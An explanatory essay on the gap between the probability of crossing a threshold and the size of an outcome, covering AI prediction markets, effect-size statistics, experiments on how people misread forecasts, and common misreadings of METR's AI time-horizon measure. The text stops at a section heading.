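# Probability and magnitude in claims about AI capability and risk

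## What the chance of crossing a threshold does and does not tell you

Forecasts and test results about artificial intelligence often give the probability that a quantity, such as a date, a death toll or a test score, passes a fixed point called the *threshold*. For example, a researcher might estimate the chance that machines will match human abilities before 2030, or that an AI-related disaster will kill more than some number of people. A laboratory might judge how likely it is that a new model has reached a dangerous level of skill. The *crossing probability* is the chance that the quantity ends up beyond the threshold. The *magnitude* is how large the quantity is, including how far beyond the threshold it lies. Neither can be inferred from the other without further information, because the magnitude may be tiny when crossing is likely and enormous when it is unlikely.

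For example, Kalshi, an online prediction market where people trade contracts on future events, has a market on which company will have the top-ranked model for coding on 31 December 2026. The ranking comes from LiveBench, a public set of tests whose operators periodically rewrite the questions so that models cannot rely on memorised answers. A contract pays one dollar if its company comes first, so traders can read its price in cents as a rough percentage chance of that happening. In late August 2026, the contract on Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traded close to 60 cents.

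A 60% chance of finishing first could mean that Anthropic will probably be on top, by whatever margin, but it could also sound like a claim that Anthropic is well ahead. *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 商傳媒, explained the price as a sign that traders thought Anthropic was two points ahead. Anthropic did lead by about two points on LiveBench at the time, with 85.99 for Claude Fable 5 against 83.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody could have worked out that gap from the price. The writer may have combined the two facts in a hurry, but the report as printed misreads a probability as a margin.

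Under Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* terms, the contract pays the same dollar for a win by a hundredth of a point as for a win by ten points. The payout changes only in an exact tie, when the backers of the tied companies share it. The two-point gap also did not determine the probability. The 商傳媒 report also covered a panel of eight experts whose median estimate for Anthropic was 35.0%, a little below the 36.7% they gave OpenAI. The traders and the panel could all look up the same scores, but their estimates were 25 percentage points apart.

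A milder case appeared in October. 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, reported that traders on Polymarket, another prediction market, gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month, with Anthropic at 23% and OpenAI below 1%. 吳 called this an overwhelming lead and took it as a sign of Google's research achievements. Google did lead in the odds, and the article gives no figure for how much better its model was. A reader could still conclude from the odds that OpenAI was far behind, when a model only slightly worse than the best would also have had poor odds. Nobody is on record making this mistake, and the difference between a documented error and one that the wording merely permits matters in every case that follows.

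### Crossing probability, conditional excess and expected overshoot

Let X stand for the quantity of interest and t for the threshold. The crossing probability is P(X > t). To describe how far past the threshold things go, take only the cases in which X exceeds t and average the distance. This is the *conditional excess*, E[X − t | X > t], where E means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the bar means "given that". Multiplying the two gives the *expected overshoot*:

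P(X > t) × E[X − t | X > t]

The expected overshoot counts every case that falls short of the threshold as zero.

Suppose two AI tools change how fast a team works, and 1x is the team's speed with no tool. The threshold is 1x, so any speed-up crosses it.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | 90% chance of 1.1x, 10% chance of 0.9x | 20% chance of 10x, 80% chance of 1x |
| Crossing probability | 90% | 20% |
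| Conditional excess | 0.1x | 9x |
| Expected overshoot | 0.09x | 1.8x |
| Mean | 1.08x | 2.8x |

Weighting each outcome by its probability gives a mean of 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.08 for A and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 for B. (A's mean is 0.08 above the threshold, slightly less than its expected overshoot, because the mean also counts the slow-down.) A is much more likely to cross the threshold, but its expected overshoot is a twentieth of B's. A manager who has to show some improvement by Friday should therefore choose A, while one who can spread the risk over many independent projects should choose B.

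B's 20% also depends on the exact wording of the threshold. If "above 1x" becomes "at least 1x", B's crossing probability rises to 100%, although the tool hasn't changed. If the threshold rises to 2x, A drops from 90% to zero while B stays at 20%. An exceedance table, which lists the crossing probability at several thresholds on one scale, would make these changes easy to see.

Some prediction markets come close to providing a full probability distribution. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* covers the company's value when it first sells shares to the public, and splits the possible values into bands. One set of prices implied a chance of about 66% that the value would be between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion, 18% for the next quarter-trillion, 7% for the one after that and less than 1% for each of the two highest bands. Together, these imply a chance of a little over 90% that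 the value exceeds $1.5 trillion, about 25% that it exceeds $1.75 trillion, and less than 10% that it exceeds $2 trillion. A headline that gave only the 90% figure would be accurate, but it would leave out that about 70% of that probability is in the band just above $1.5 trillion.

### How better information raises the chance and leaves the size alone

Systems A and B have very differently shaped outcomes, and one might suspect that the trouble lies there. It does not go away with the ordinary bell curve, or normal distribution. Call the mean μ and the spread σ, where the spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how far outcomes typically fall from the mean. Then

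P(X > t) = Φ((μ − t)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The formula takes the expected lead over the threshold, μ − t, and counts how many spreads fit into it. The probability depends on that count alone.

Suppose a forecaster expects one model to beat another by 2 points on a test, and the threshold is a lead of zero. The table shows how the chance of crossing that threshold changes as the forecaster's uncertainty shrinks.

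| Spread | Expected lead | Crossing probability | Conditional excess | Expected overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 2 points | 60% | 7.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 2 points | 2 points | 84% | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 1 point | 2 points | 97.7% | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |

The forecaster has perhaps seen more test results between the second row and the third. The chance of a win rises by almost 14 percentage points, but the expected lead does not change. The conditional excess falls, because the wider curve allowed for some very large wins that the new evidence has ruled out. Somebody who followed only the headline percentage might well conclude that the model had pulled further ahead. For a model that the forecaster expects to lose by 2 points, the same evidence lowers the chance of a win from 16% to 2.3%.

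The first row happens to match the Kalshi price. A 60% chance fits an expected lead of 2 points if the spread is 8 points, but it also fits an expected lead of 0.25 points with a spread of 1, or 5 points with a spread of 20.

### When a higher chance does imply a larger effect

If the shape and spread of the distribution are known and fixed, the mean can also be calculated from the chance of crossing the threshold. *High Chances and Close Margins* (Urminsky, Shen and Nero, 2018) points out that, for a normal distribution with a known spread, the chance of winning and the expected margin can each be calculated from the other. A higher chance then always implies a higher mean.

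Professional basketball in the United States comes close to this ideal. Urminsky and colleagues collected forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, which published both a chance of winning and an expected margin for each game. A favourite with a 54% chance of winning had an expected margin of 1 point. The margin was 2.5 points at 59%, 5.5 at 71%, 10 at 84% and 14 at 91%. Each percentage implies how many spreads the expected margin is above zero, and dividing the margin by that number gives a spread of between 10 and 11 points every time. A fan who knows the spread can therefore correctly turn a 71% chance into a margin of five or six points, although participants in the experiments, who saw only the percentages, guessed margins that were too wide. The league plays hundreds of games a year under the same rules, so forecasters can measure how far results scatter around their predictions.

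Elections are a harder case. Urminsky and colleagues note that during the 2016 US presidential race, forecasters argued less about the predicted vote share than about the chance of winning that was supposed to follow from it. Their predicted margins were similar, but they disagreed about how uncertain those margins were.

Most claims about AI lack basketball's long season of comparable past events from which to measure the spread, because the models and the tests change every few months. Forecasters therefore have to judge the spread, and two who publish the same percentage may have quite different spreads in mind. The shape of the distribution is also uncertain. In the LiveBench contest, seven of the eight panellists thought the ranking was most likely to be upset by the release of a GPT-5.6 model under OpenAI's Codex coding brand, which the GPT-5.6 family still lacked. Because that model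 may or may not arrive before the deadline, the distribution of Anthropic's final lead probably has two humps rather than the single hump of a bell curve.

The chance of being ahead depends a good deal on the shape of the distribution, even when the mean and spread are known. With an expected lead of 2 points and a spread of 2 points, a bell curve gives an 84% chance of being ahead. If a tie and a four-point lead are equally likely, the mean and spread are the same, but the chance of being ahead is 50%. An 80% chance of leading by one point and a 20% chance of leading by six also give the same mean and spread, and in that case the lead is certain.

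Many of the quantities that people worry or hope about in AI, such as money lost, lives lost and multiples of working speed, also cannot fall below zero and have no obvious upper limit. These look more like system B than like a basketball score, and unlikely outcomes can account for most of the mean. Comparisons across different claims are even weaker. An 80% chance of crossing a threshold on one scale and a 30% chance on another do not show which effect is larger, because the thresholds differ as well as the spreads.

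The probability of crossing a threshold supports some conclusions on its own. If it exceeds 50%, the median outcome lies beyond the threshold. If the quantity cannot fall below zero, its mean must be at least the threshold multiplied by that probability. For example, a 10% chance that an incident costs more than $1 billion implies an expected cost of at least $100 million, but sets no upper limit on it.

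### Effect size and the probability of superiority

Much of the evidence about AI comes from comparing groups, for instance people who work with an AI system and people who work without it. The measure of magnitude in such a comparison is an *effect size*, a number for how much something changes an outcome. It may be a plain difference, a ratio or a number of standard deviations. Coe (2002), in *It's the Effect Size, Stupid*, explains the idea with an experiment on 38 children, half of whom heard a story at nine in the morning and half at three in the afternoon. The morning group answered 15.2 questions out of 20 correctly on average and the afternoon group 17.9. Whether 2.7 questions is a lot depends on how much children differ anyway, so Coe divides by the standard deviation of the scores, 3.3, and gets 0.8. This is the standardised difference, or *Cohen's d*:

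d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation within the groups

The psychologist Jacob Cohen called an effect size (d) of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but warned against using these labels out of context. Coe adds that an effect's practical importance depends on costs and benefits, and that a cheap change with an effect size of only 0.1 could be well worth making if it helped every pupil.

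The *probability of superiority* expresses the same comparison as the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the difference between their scores has a spread √2 times as wide, so the probability of superiority is Φ(d/√2). A d of 0.2 gives about 56%, 0.5 gives 64% and 0.8 gives 71%. Even with an effect that Cohen would call large, then, the person from the lower-scoring group scores higher in 29 pairs out of 100. For the heights of American men and women, d is about 2, and the man is taller in 92% of random pairs.

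Ruscio and Gera (2013), in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*, recommend a version of the probability of superiority that doesn't assume scores follow a bell curve. It compares every member of one group with every member of the other, counts one for a win and a half for a tie, and divides the total by the number of pairs. For the scores 2, 3, 4 against 1, 2, 3, the result is 7 out of 9, or 78%. They consider it a strength that extreme scores hardly affect the result, which is a fair point for exam results or questionnaires. But if the 4 becomes 400, the result is still 78%, while the difference between the two averages grows from 1 to 133. If the rare extreme result is what matters, as it is with system B, this robustness leaves out the relevant information. The probability of superiority is itself a crossing probability, where X is the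 difference between the scores of two randomly chosen people, one from each group, and the threshold is zero.

An effect of fixed size can also change a pass rate by very different amounts, depending on where the pass mark lies. Coe takes a school where half the pupils reach a standard benchmark in England's national exams at sixteen, and calculates that an effect of 0.6 across all subjects would raise that share to 73%. If the benchmark were so hard that only 2% of pupils reached it, the same bell-curve calculation would raise the share to about 7%. The same improvement by pupils therefore adds 23 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second, although the share grows by less than half in the first and more than triples in the second.

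The *probability of direction*, another percentage that is easy to confuse with these, is the chance, given the data, that an effect has the sign it appears to have. *Indices of Effect Existence and Significance in the Bayesian Framework* defines it as the share of the probability distribution for the effect that lies on the same side of zero as the median. Suppose a study finds a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. With 100 people in each group and no strong opinion beforehand, the probability that the true effect is positive is about 76%. With 2,000 in each group and the same measured difference, it is 99.9%. The probability of superiority is 53% in both cases, because the effect is equally small and only the certainty about its sign has grown. *Illustrating Bayesian Indices of Effect Existence and Practical Significance in Anesthesiology Trials* classes the probability of direction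 as a measure of whether an effect exists and shows that it corresponds closely to the p-value.

A p-value is the probability, under a specified model that usually assumes no effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) states that it does not measure the size of an effect. A p-value depends on the number of people studied as well as on the effect, so the difference of 0.1 above gives a p-value of about 0.48 in the small study and 0.002 in the large one. Studies of different sizes can also find quite different effects and report the same p-value, as *Null hypothesis significance tests* (Schneider, 2014) observes.

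## Experiments on how people read probabilities

Psychologists, political scientists and marketing researchers have tested whether readers mistake a probability for a size, using election forecasts, basketball games, wine ratings and the side effects of medicines. They mostly find that people do. Many participants were online workers paid a small fee for a few minutes' attention, and the experiments did not use claims about AI. The results are evidence of a general habit, which someone reading a particular headline about AI may or may not share.

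### Guessing the margin from the chance

In the simplest test, people see either a probability or a magnitude and guess the other. Between August and November 2016, Urminsky and colleagues recruited 1,244 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some participants, chosen at random, saw FiveThirtyEight's latest forecast at the time of Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the US presidential election and guessed its forecast of her vote share. The others saw the vote share and guessed the chance. Participants guessed FiveThirtyEight's forecasts rather than making their own because people's hopes for a candidate bias their predictions.

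The people who saw the chance of winning, which averaged 75%, guessed a vote share of 60.6%, while the website's figure was 52.5%. In a race between two candidates, that is a lead of 21 points instead of 5. The people who saw the vote share guessed a 59% chance of winning, while the website's figure was 74%. In each of the five waves of the survey, the first group overestimated the lead and the second underestimated the chance of winning.

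The format also affected how people felt about the race. Four days before the election, 226 other participants saw either a 64% chance of Clinton winning or a Clinton lead of 51.5% to 48.5%, and rated the news on a seven-point scale from very good to very bad. Those who saw the chance gave ratings that were on average 1.75 points from the middle of the scale, compared with 1.38 for those who saw the lead. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they intended to vote.

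The participants' lower guesses may have been better than the website's forecast, since Clinton lost and forecasters had disagreed about her chances all along. Urminsky and colleagues' basketball experiment avoids that problem. They showed 221 people either the favourite's chance of winning or its expected margin for four of the professional games described earlier. People who saw the chances guessed too wide a margin for all four games. People who saw the margins guessed too low a chance for every game except the closest, where the favourite's chance was 54% and there was little room to guess too low.

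In a further experiment, 418 people decided how to bet a possible $5 bonus on one of two games. Each dollar on the winning team would pay $3. In a lopsided game, the people who saw a 91% chance for the favourite put $2.39 more on it than on the underdog, while those who saw a 14-point margin put only $1.62 more. In a close game, the format made no significant difference. According to Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them*, the effect on betting held regardless of how familiar people were with basketball. The payout depended only on which team won, not on the margin. At $3 for each dollar, a team with a 91% chance of winning is an excellent bet, so the people who saw the chance made the better decision here.

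### A jar of marbles with a correct answer

In elections and sports, participants have to imagine how widely results scatter around a forecast, so Urminsky and colleagues gave 197 people a problem in which the rules determine the scatter. A jar holds 99 marbles, some red and some green, and every possible number of red ones is equally likely. Somebody draws a marble 20 times, putting it back each time, and counts the reds. A statistician then weights every possible jar by how likely it is to produce that count. This gives both the chance that most of the marbles are red and the expected lead of red over green.

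| Red marbles among the 20 draws | Expected lead of red over green | Chance that most marbles are red |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 marbles | 67% |
| 12 | 18 marbles | 81% |
| 13 | 27 marbles | 91% |
| 14 | 36 marbles | 96% |

Each extra red marble among the draws always adds 9 marbles to the expected lead, but the amount it adds to the chance falls from 14 percentage points at first to less than 6 by the last row. Participants saw either the lead or the chance for each of the four samples, but not the draws. They guessed the other figure and could earn up to a dollar for accuracy. For all four samples, they again guessed leads that were too large and chances that were too low.

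Hardly anyone could do this calculation in their head, so mistakes were to be expected. But the guesses erred in the same direction every time, whereas random mistakes would have fallen on both sides of the right answer. Urminsky and colleagues don't settle on a cause. People may use unrelated rules of thumb for the two questions, or they may have a consistent but mistaken idea of how uncertain the outcome is. The election figures fit the second explanation fairly well. By the bell-curve formula that links chance and margin, FiveThirtyEight's numbers imply a spread of about 4 points in the vote share. Someone who assumed a spread of 12 to 15 points would make both of the participants' errors, and the errors would be about the same size.

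### An 87% chance or 55% of the vote

A larger experiment found the same two errors and started an argument about what they meant. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) surveyed 4,151 members of a standing panel run by the American pollster Pew Research Center. Participants read about an invented Senate race between candidate A, who shared most of their views, and candidate B, who was less qualified. The forecast gave A's expected share of the vote, A's chance of winning, or both. In the version most favourable to A, these were 55% and 87%. The table shows the average guesses of people who saw only one of these figures.

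| Forecast | Average guess of A's vote share | Average guess of A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

Some people mistook the chance of winning for the vote share. Of those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it, such as about 87% of the vote for an 87% chance. Westwood and colleagues round this to one person in ten. When the forecast gave both figures, only 2.1% made the mistake. This confusion explains only part of the effect. If 8.6% of the group had answered 87% and everybody else had answered 56.5%, the average would have been about 59%, well below the actual 64.6%. Most of the exaggeration must therefore have come from people who knew that the two numbers were different and still expected too large a win.

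Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points either way, which is too small to fit a 55% share with an 87% chance of winning. If the margin has its usual meaning, that the true figure should fall inside it 95 times in 100, a candidate with 55% would be almost certain to win. An 87% chance implies a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. This flaw probably matters little, because the margin of error had no effect on people's answers and the guess of 64.6% would be too high under any reasonable spread. For that share to fit an 87% chance, the standard deviation would have to be about 13 points.

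Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, objected that the experiment's results contradicted its conclusion, because people who saw probabilities were underconfident, not overconfident. Silver has a point about the chance of winning. People who saw a forecast of 87% put A's chance at only 69.9%, and Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters* says that the study does not show voters overestimating that chance. But the same people expected A to get 64.6% of the vote, which would make victory all but certain with a spread of 4.4 points. A 69.9% chance corresponds to only about 52% of the vote. The participants misjudged the conversion between vote share and chance of winning in both directions, so they were too cautious about who would win and expected too large a victory.

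Westwood and colleagues also argue that probability forecasts keep people from voting. Their evidence is a game in which 1,171 people could pay a dollar to "vote" for their team, then gained two dollars if it won and lost two if it didn't. Moving a team's chance 20 points away from even odds lowered voting by 3.4%. It is unclear how far this result applies to real elections. In the main survey, about 93% of participants said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw.

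### When 90% of people prefer one product

A poll result can mislead in the same way. The share of people who prefer A to B is also a crossing probability, where the threshold is a difference of zero between a person's ratings of A and B. In *People Believe If 90% Prefer A over B, A Must Be Much Better*, Overton, Evangelidis and Vosgerau (2024) asked how large a difference people infer from that share.

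Suppose people rate two products, A and B, from 1 to 10, every pair of ratings is equally likely, and ties don't count. Those who prefer A then rate it 3.67 points higher on average, and those who prefer B rate B higher by the same amount. If 90% prefer A, the average gap across everyone is 0.9 × 3.67 − 0.1 × 3.67, or 2.93 points. If 60% prefer A, it is 0.73. Average gaps in large collections of real ratings for jokes, beers and films were close to what this calculation predicts. The gap can be much larger where people love one option and hate the other, so it can't be worked out from a poll result alone.

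In one experiment, 86 master's students on a data analytics course read that 500 people had rated two Chardonnays from 1 to 6. The students then chose the most likely gap between the average ratings, and two of those who answered correctly would win €25. Among students told that 60% of the raters preferred wine A, 75% chose a gap of more than one point, though the same arithmetic gives about half a point. Among those told that 90% preferred it, 64% chose more than two points, though the arithmetic gives about 1.9. Overton and colleagues report a 93% error rate for the 90% group because they counted only gaps of up to one point as correct. That standard is too strict for a question about average ratings, but most students also overestimated the gap by the looser one.

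Another experiment used two beers that hundreds of users of a review site had rated from 1 to 5, with 94% preferring the first. Two hundred participants each arranged 100 imaginary raters by how much more they liked one beer than the other. Each arrangement had to show 94 raters preferring the first beer, but nearly all of them made the average difference in ratings too large. Participants put too few raters at the smallest difference, half a point, and too many at the largest.

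The guesses about American football were even further off. Participants learned that opinion favoured one team in a past Super Bowl, the sport's championship game, by 62% to 38%. They guessed that experts had predicted an average winning margin of 13.1 points, but the experts' average was 1.0. For another Super Bowl, with 72% on one side, the guess was 13.6 points and the experts' average was 1.9. The guesses hardly changed between the two games, so participants may not have been converting the percentage into a margin. They may instead have named a typical margin for a winning team. That would be a conditional excess, whereas the experts' average also included predictions that the other team would win.

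These misreadings can change what people buy. Overton and colleagues asked 451 people to choose between hotel A at $125 a night and hotel B at $98. When participants saw average ratings of 87 for A and 75 for B, out of 100, 42% chose hotel A. When they read that 70% of people had rated hotel A higher, 76% chose it. A 70% preference is compatible with many gaps between average ratings, and 12 points was the average gap in the researchers' simulations.

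### Why a likely outcome seems a large one

Overton and colleagues suggest that people treat probability and magnitude as interchangeable because they usually rise together. Kupor and Laurin (2020), in *Probable Cause*, offer a different explanation. In ten studies of consumer products, they found that people expect a more probable benefit or harm to be larger, and perceive it as larger even when they have identical, objective information about its actual size. Kupor and Laurin attribute this to a belief that a high probability comes from a powerful cause and that powerful causes have large effects.

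In one of these studies, which Overton and colleagues describe, some participants read that 68% of people who take the allergy medicine Claritin experience coughing, and others read that 7% do. The first group thought that someone taking it would cough more than the second group did. That answer is defensible, because a typical user coughs more if more users cough at all. It is also often sensible to believe that whatever makes an outcome more likely also makes it larger. A higher dose of a drug can make a side effect both more common and worse, and in the basketball forecasts a stronger team has both a better chance and a wider expected margin. Inferring size from probability is harder to defend once people know the size of the outcome, because the probability then adds no information about it.

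### When severity raises the probability

Severity can also influence which likelihood level people choose. Many weather services issue warnings on a grid with four levels of likelihood, from very low to high, and four levels of severity, from minimal to severe. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) gave 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia descriptions of possible damage with its numerical probability, and asked them to pick a cell on the grid. The grid shows severity separately, so they didn't need to raise the likelihood to signal danger. Overall, they still chose higher likelihood levels for severe damage than for minor damage with the same probability.

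The pattern varied between countries. In a first study with 150 people, it appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In a second with 213, it appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in the Philippines or Malaysia. The reversal in Indonesia and the Philippines suggests that the effect is not very stable, although Liefgreen and colleagues point out that the survey was not in the Malaysian and Filipino participants' first language. In all four countries, the more severe a participant judged the damage to be, the more likely they tended to rate it.

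The second study also asked participants to convert likelihood levels back into percentages, and overall they gave higher percentages when the damage was severe. Severity can therefore inflate a probability twice, first when a forecaster chooses a category and again when someone else interprets it. Few participants seemed to do this on purpose. When they directly compared the two ways of issuing a warning, 17% to 32% of them, depending on the country, preferred the one that raised the likelihood for severe damage.

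A forecaster who is unsure of the exact probability of a deadly flood may be right to lean upwards, because failing to warn people usually does far more harm than a false alarm. Liefgreen and colleagues accept this argument but think well-calibrated probabilities would serve people best if forecasters could produce them. Users of a forecast differ in how readily they should act, and they can't apply their own standard to a probability that the forecaster has already raised out of caution.

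### What "possible" and "certain" suggest about size

Many forecasts use words instead of percentages, and these words can also imply a size. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, showed 50 people charts of varying outcomes. One chart showed the lifetimes of a sample of laptop batteries, which ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, with most near the middle. Participants filled the gaps in "It is certain that the battery will last ... hours" and "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours". Across this and two similar examples, more than three-quarters completed the "certain" sentence with the lowest value on the chart, and about as many completed the "possible" sentence with the highest. Most added "at least" to the first sentence and "up to" to the second.

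Both of those values were rare. Only about one battery in twenty lasted the full 3.5 hours. Yet when Juanchich and colleagues asked Norwegian students what probability a speaker means by "possible", the average answer was 53%. A writer who says that a battery may possibly last 3.5 hours is probably naming the best case, so a reader who takes this to mean an even chance overestimates the probability by a factor of about ten. The preference for the highest value persisted when the researchers changed the shape of the chart, and it was strongest when the highest value was also the most common.

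Percentages did not have this effect. In a separate experiment with 93 people, 92% of the answers for "around a 50% chance" were values from the middle of the chart, as were 73% of those for "around a 90% chance". For "around a 10% chance", most answers came from either end of the chart, where outcomes that rare actually lay. Participants here were shown the whole range of outcomes and their frequencies, whereas those in the election experiments, whom percentages misled badly, had to imagine them when guessing Clinton's vote share.

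### Experts and the precision of an average

Experts also misread uncertainty. *An Illusion of Predictability in Scientific Results* (Zhang et al., 2023) reports three experiments in which medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty saw different charts of the same findings. Some charts showed only how precisely the researchers had estimated each group's average, as error bars in scientific papers often do. Others showed how widely individual results varied, or showed both. Experts who saw only the precision of the averages overestimated how much the treatment helped, and those who saw both kinds of uncertainty judged it more accurately.

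The error bars around an average shrink as a study includes more people, even though the people vary just as much. In the earlier example, where two groups of 2,000 differed by 0.1 standard deviations, the error bars would not overlap and the treatment would look like a clear success, although the probability of superiority is only 53%.

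## METR's time horizon: a 50% success rate read as an amount of work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI progress. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The election and basketball forecasts above gave the chance of crossing a fixed threshold, whereas a time horizon gives the task length for a fixed chance of success, so this magnitude holds only at that rate. If a headline omits the 50%, readers may think that a model with a twelve-hour horizon can reliably do tasks that take a skilled human twelve hours, when METR predicts it would fail at about half of them.

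### From human working times to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what scores on AI tests meant in the real world. METR has since expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result.

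METR first works out how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to finish the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. This affects the long tasks most. In its notes on the enlarged collection, METR reports that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

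The model then attempts every task several times, typically six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. An attempt that just misses the pass mark counts the same as one that achieves nothing.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) simplifies to

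P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, meaning how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR picks the values of h and β that best fit the model's passes and failures, with less weight on each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

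### Twelve hours at 50%, about one hour at 80%

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour and 10 minutes. (METR gives 1 hour and 16 minutes, after an adjustment that raised the figure by 9%.) The 50% horizon is about ten times the 80% horizon, which makes β about 0.6. The formula then predicts that Opus 4.6 will complete 81% of one-hour tasks, 56% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of 40-hour tasks. The last figure is an extrapolation, because none of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours.

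Opus 4.6 can therefore fail at tasks shorter than its twelve-hour time horizon and complete longer ones. It should fail nearly one in five tasks that take a person an hour, and complete some that take a week.

METR had first estimated the model's horizon at 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its fitting method. The earlier figures implied a success rate of 58% on eight-hour tasks and 37% on 40-hour tasks. Correcting the mistake cut the horizon by 2.5 hours but lowered the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks by only about two percentage points.

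A 50% success rate could mean that a model always completes half of the tasks and never the other half, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR's FAQ says the truth is in between, and gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again after a failure would help only with the mixed third. GPT-5 could therefore be dependable for one person and useless for a colleague whose tasks are just as long but of a different kind.

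### "The most misunderstood graph in AI"

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. In February 2026 *MIT Technology Review* called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) repeats the phrase and reports that optimists have used the chart to claim that machines with most of a skilled human's abilities are close, while people worried about AI safety have used it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. The chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace or how likely an AI takeover is. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx, who told *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph".

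Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author of the original paper, listed the common misinterpretations of the time horizon in January 2026. One is that the horizon is the length of time a model can work independently. Kwa defines it as the amount of human labour that the model can replace with a 50% success rate. The model is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so a twelve-hour task may take it far less than twelve hours. *The Autonomous Frontier*, a chapter of an online book from Zero Shot Press, makes this mistake. It correctly defines a one-hour task by how long it takes a person, but then describes METR's question as "How long can the model keep working on its own?"

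The hours also can't be added up across separate tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. An example of a long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially if mistakes are serious and hard to spot. It is therefore also a mistake to assume that people can delegate every task shorter than the horizon. On the fitted curve, Opus 4.6 would reach 98% only on tasks that take a person about a minute. That figure is very rough. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than METR's whole collection. The human times also come from people who were new to the task, like a freelancer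 on the first day. An employee who knows the project would often be faster, so an eight-hour task in METR's sense may take them much less than a day.

Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking than for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives a similar example from OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. People typically needed less than two minutes per task and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems at the time succeeded a little over 40% of the time. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that social media posts had applied METR's result to tasks in general, although the original paper made no such claim.

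Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI automates. A model that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix. Estimating a speedup from a horizon would require data on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest by hand. METR needed a separate study to estimate that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

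### Twice as long and twice as good

In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that, according to METR, AI "is getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. This misreads METR's finding, which was that the length of task at which models succeed 50% of the time was doubling. That length can double with only a modest change in how often a model succeeds.

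If a model's success rate falls with task length as steeply as that of Opus 4.6, doubling its time horizon raises its success rate from 50% to 60% on tasks at the old horizon, and from 80% to 86% on tasks where it already succeeded 80% of the time. A user would notice fewer failures but would hardly call the model twice as good.

"Twice as good" may not have a clear meaning on any scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the size of an improvement need a scale on which each step represents the same gain in ability, as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature, and thinks that no measure of AI provides one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, supports this with METR's data. Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among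 tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why the steepness of the curve matters

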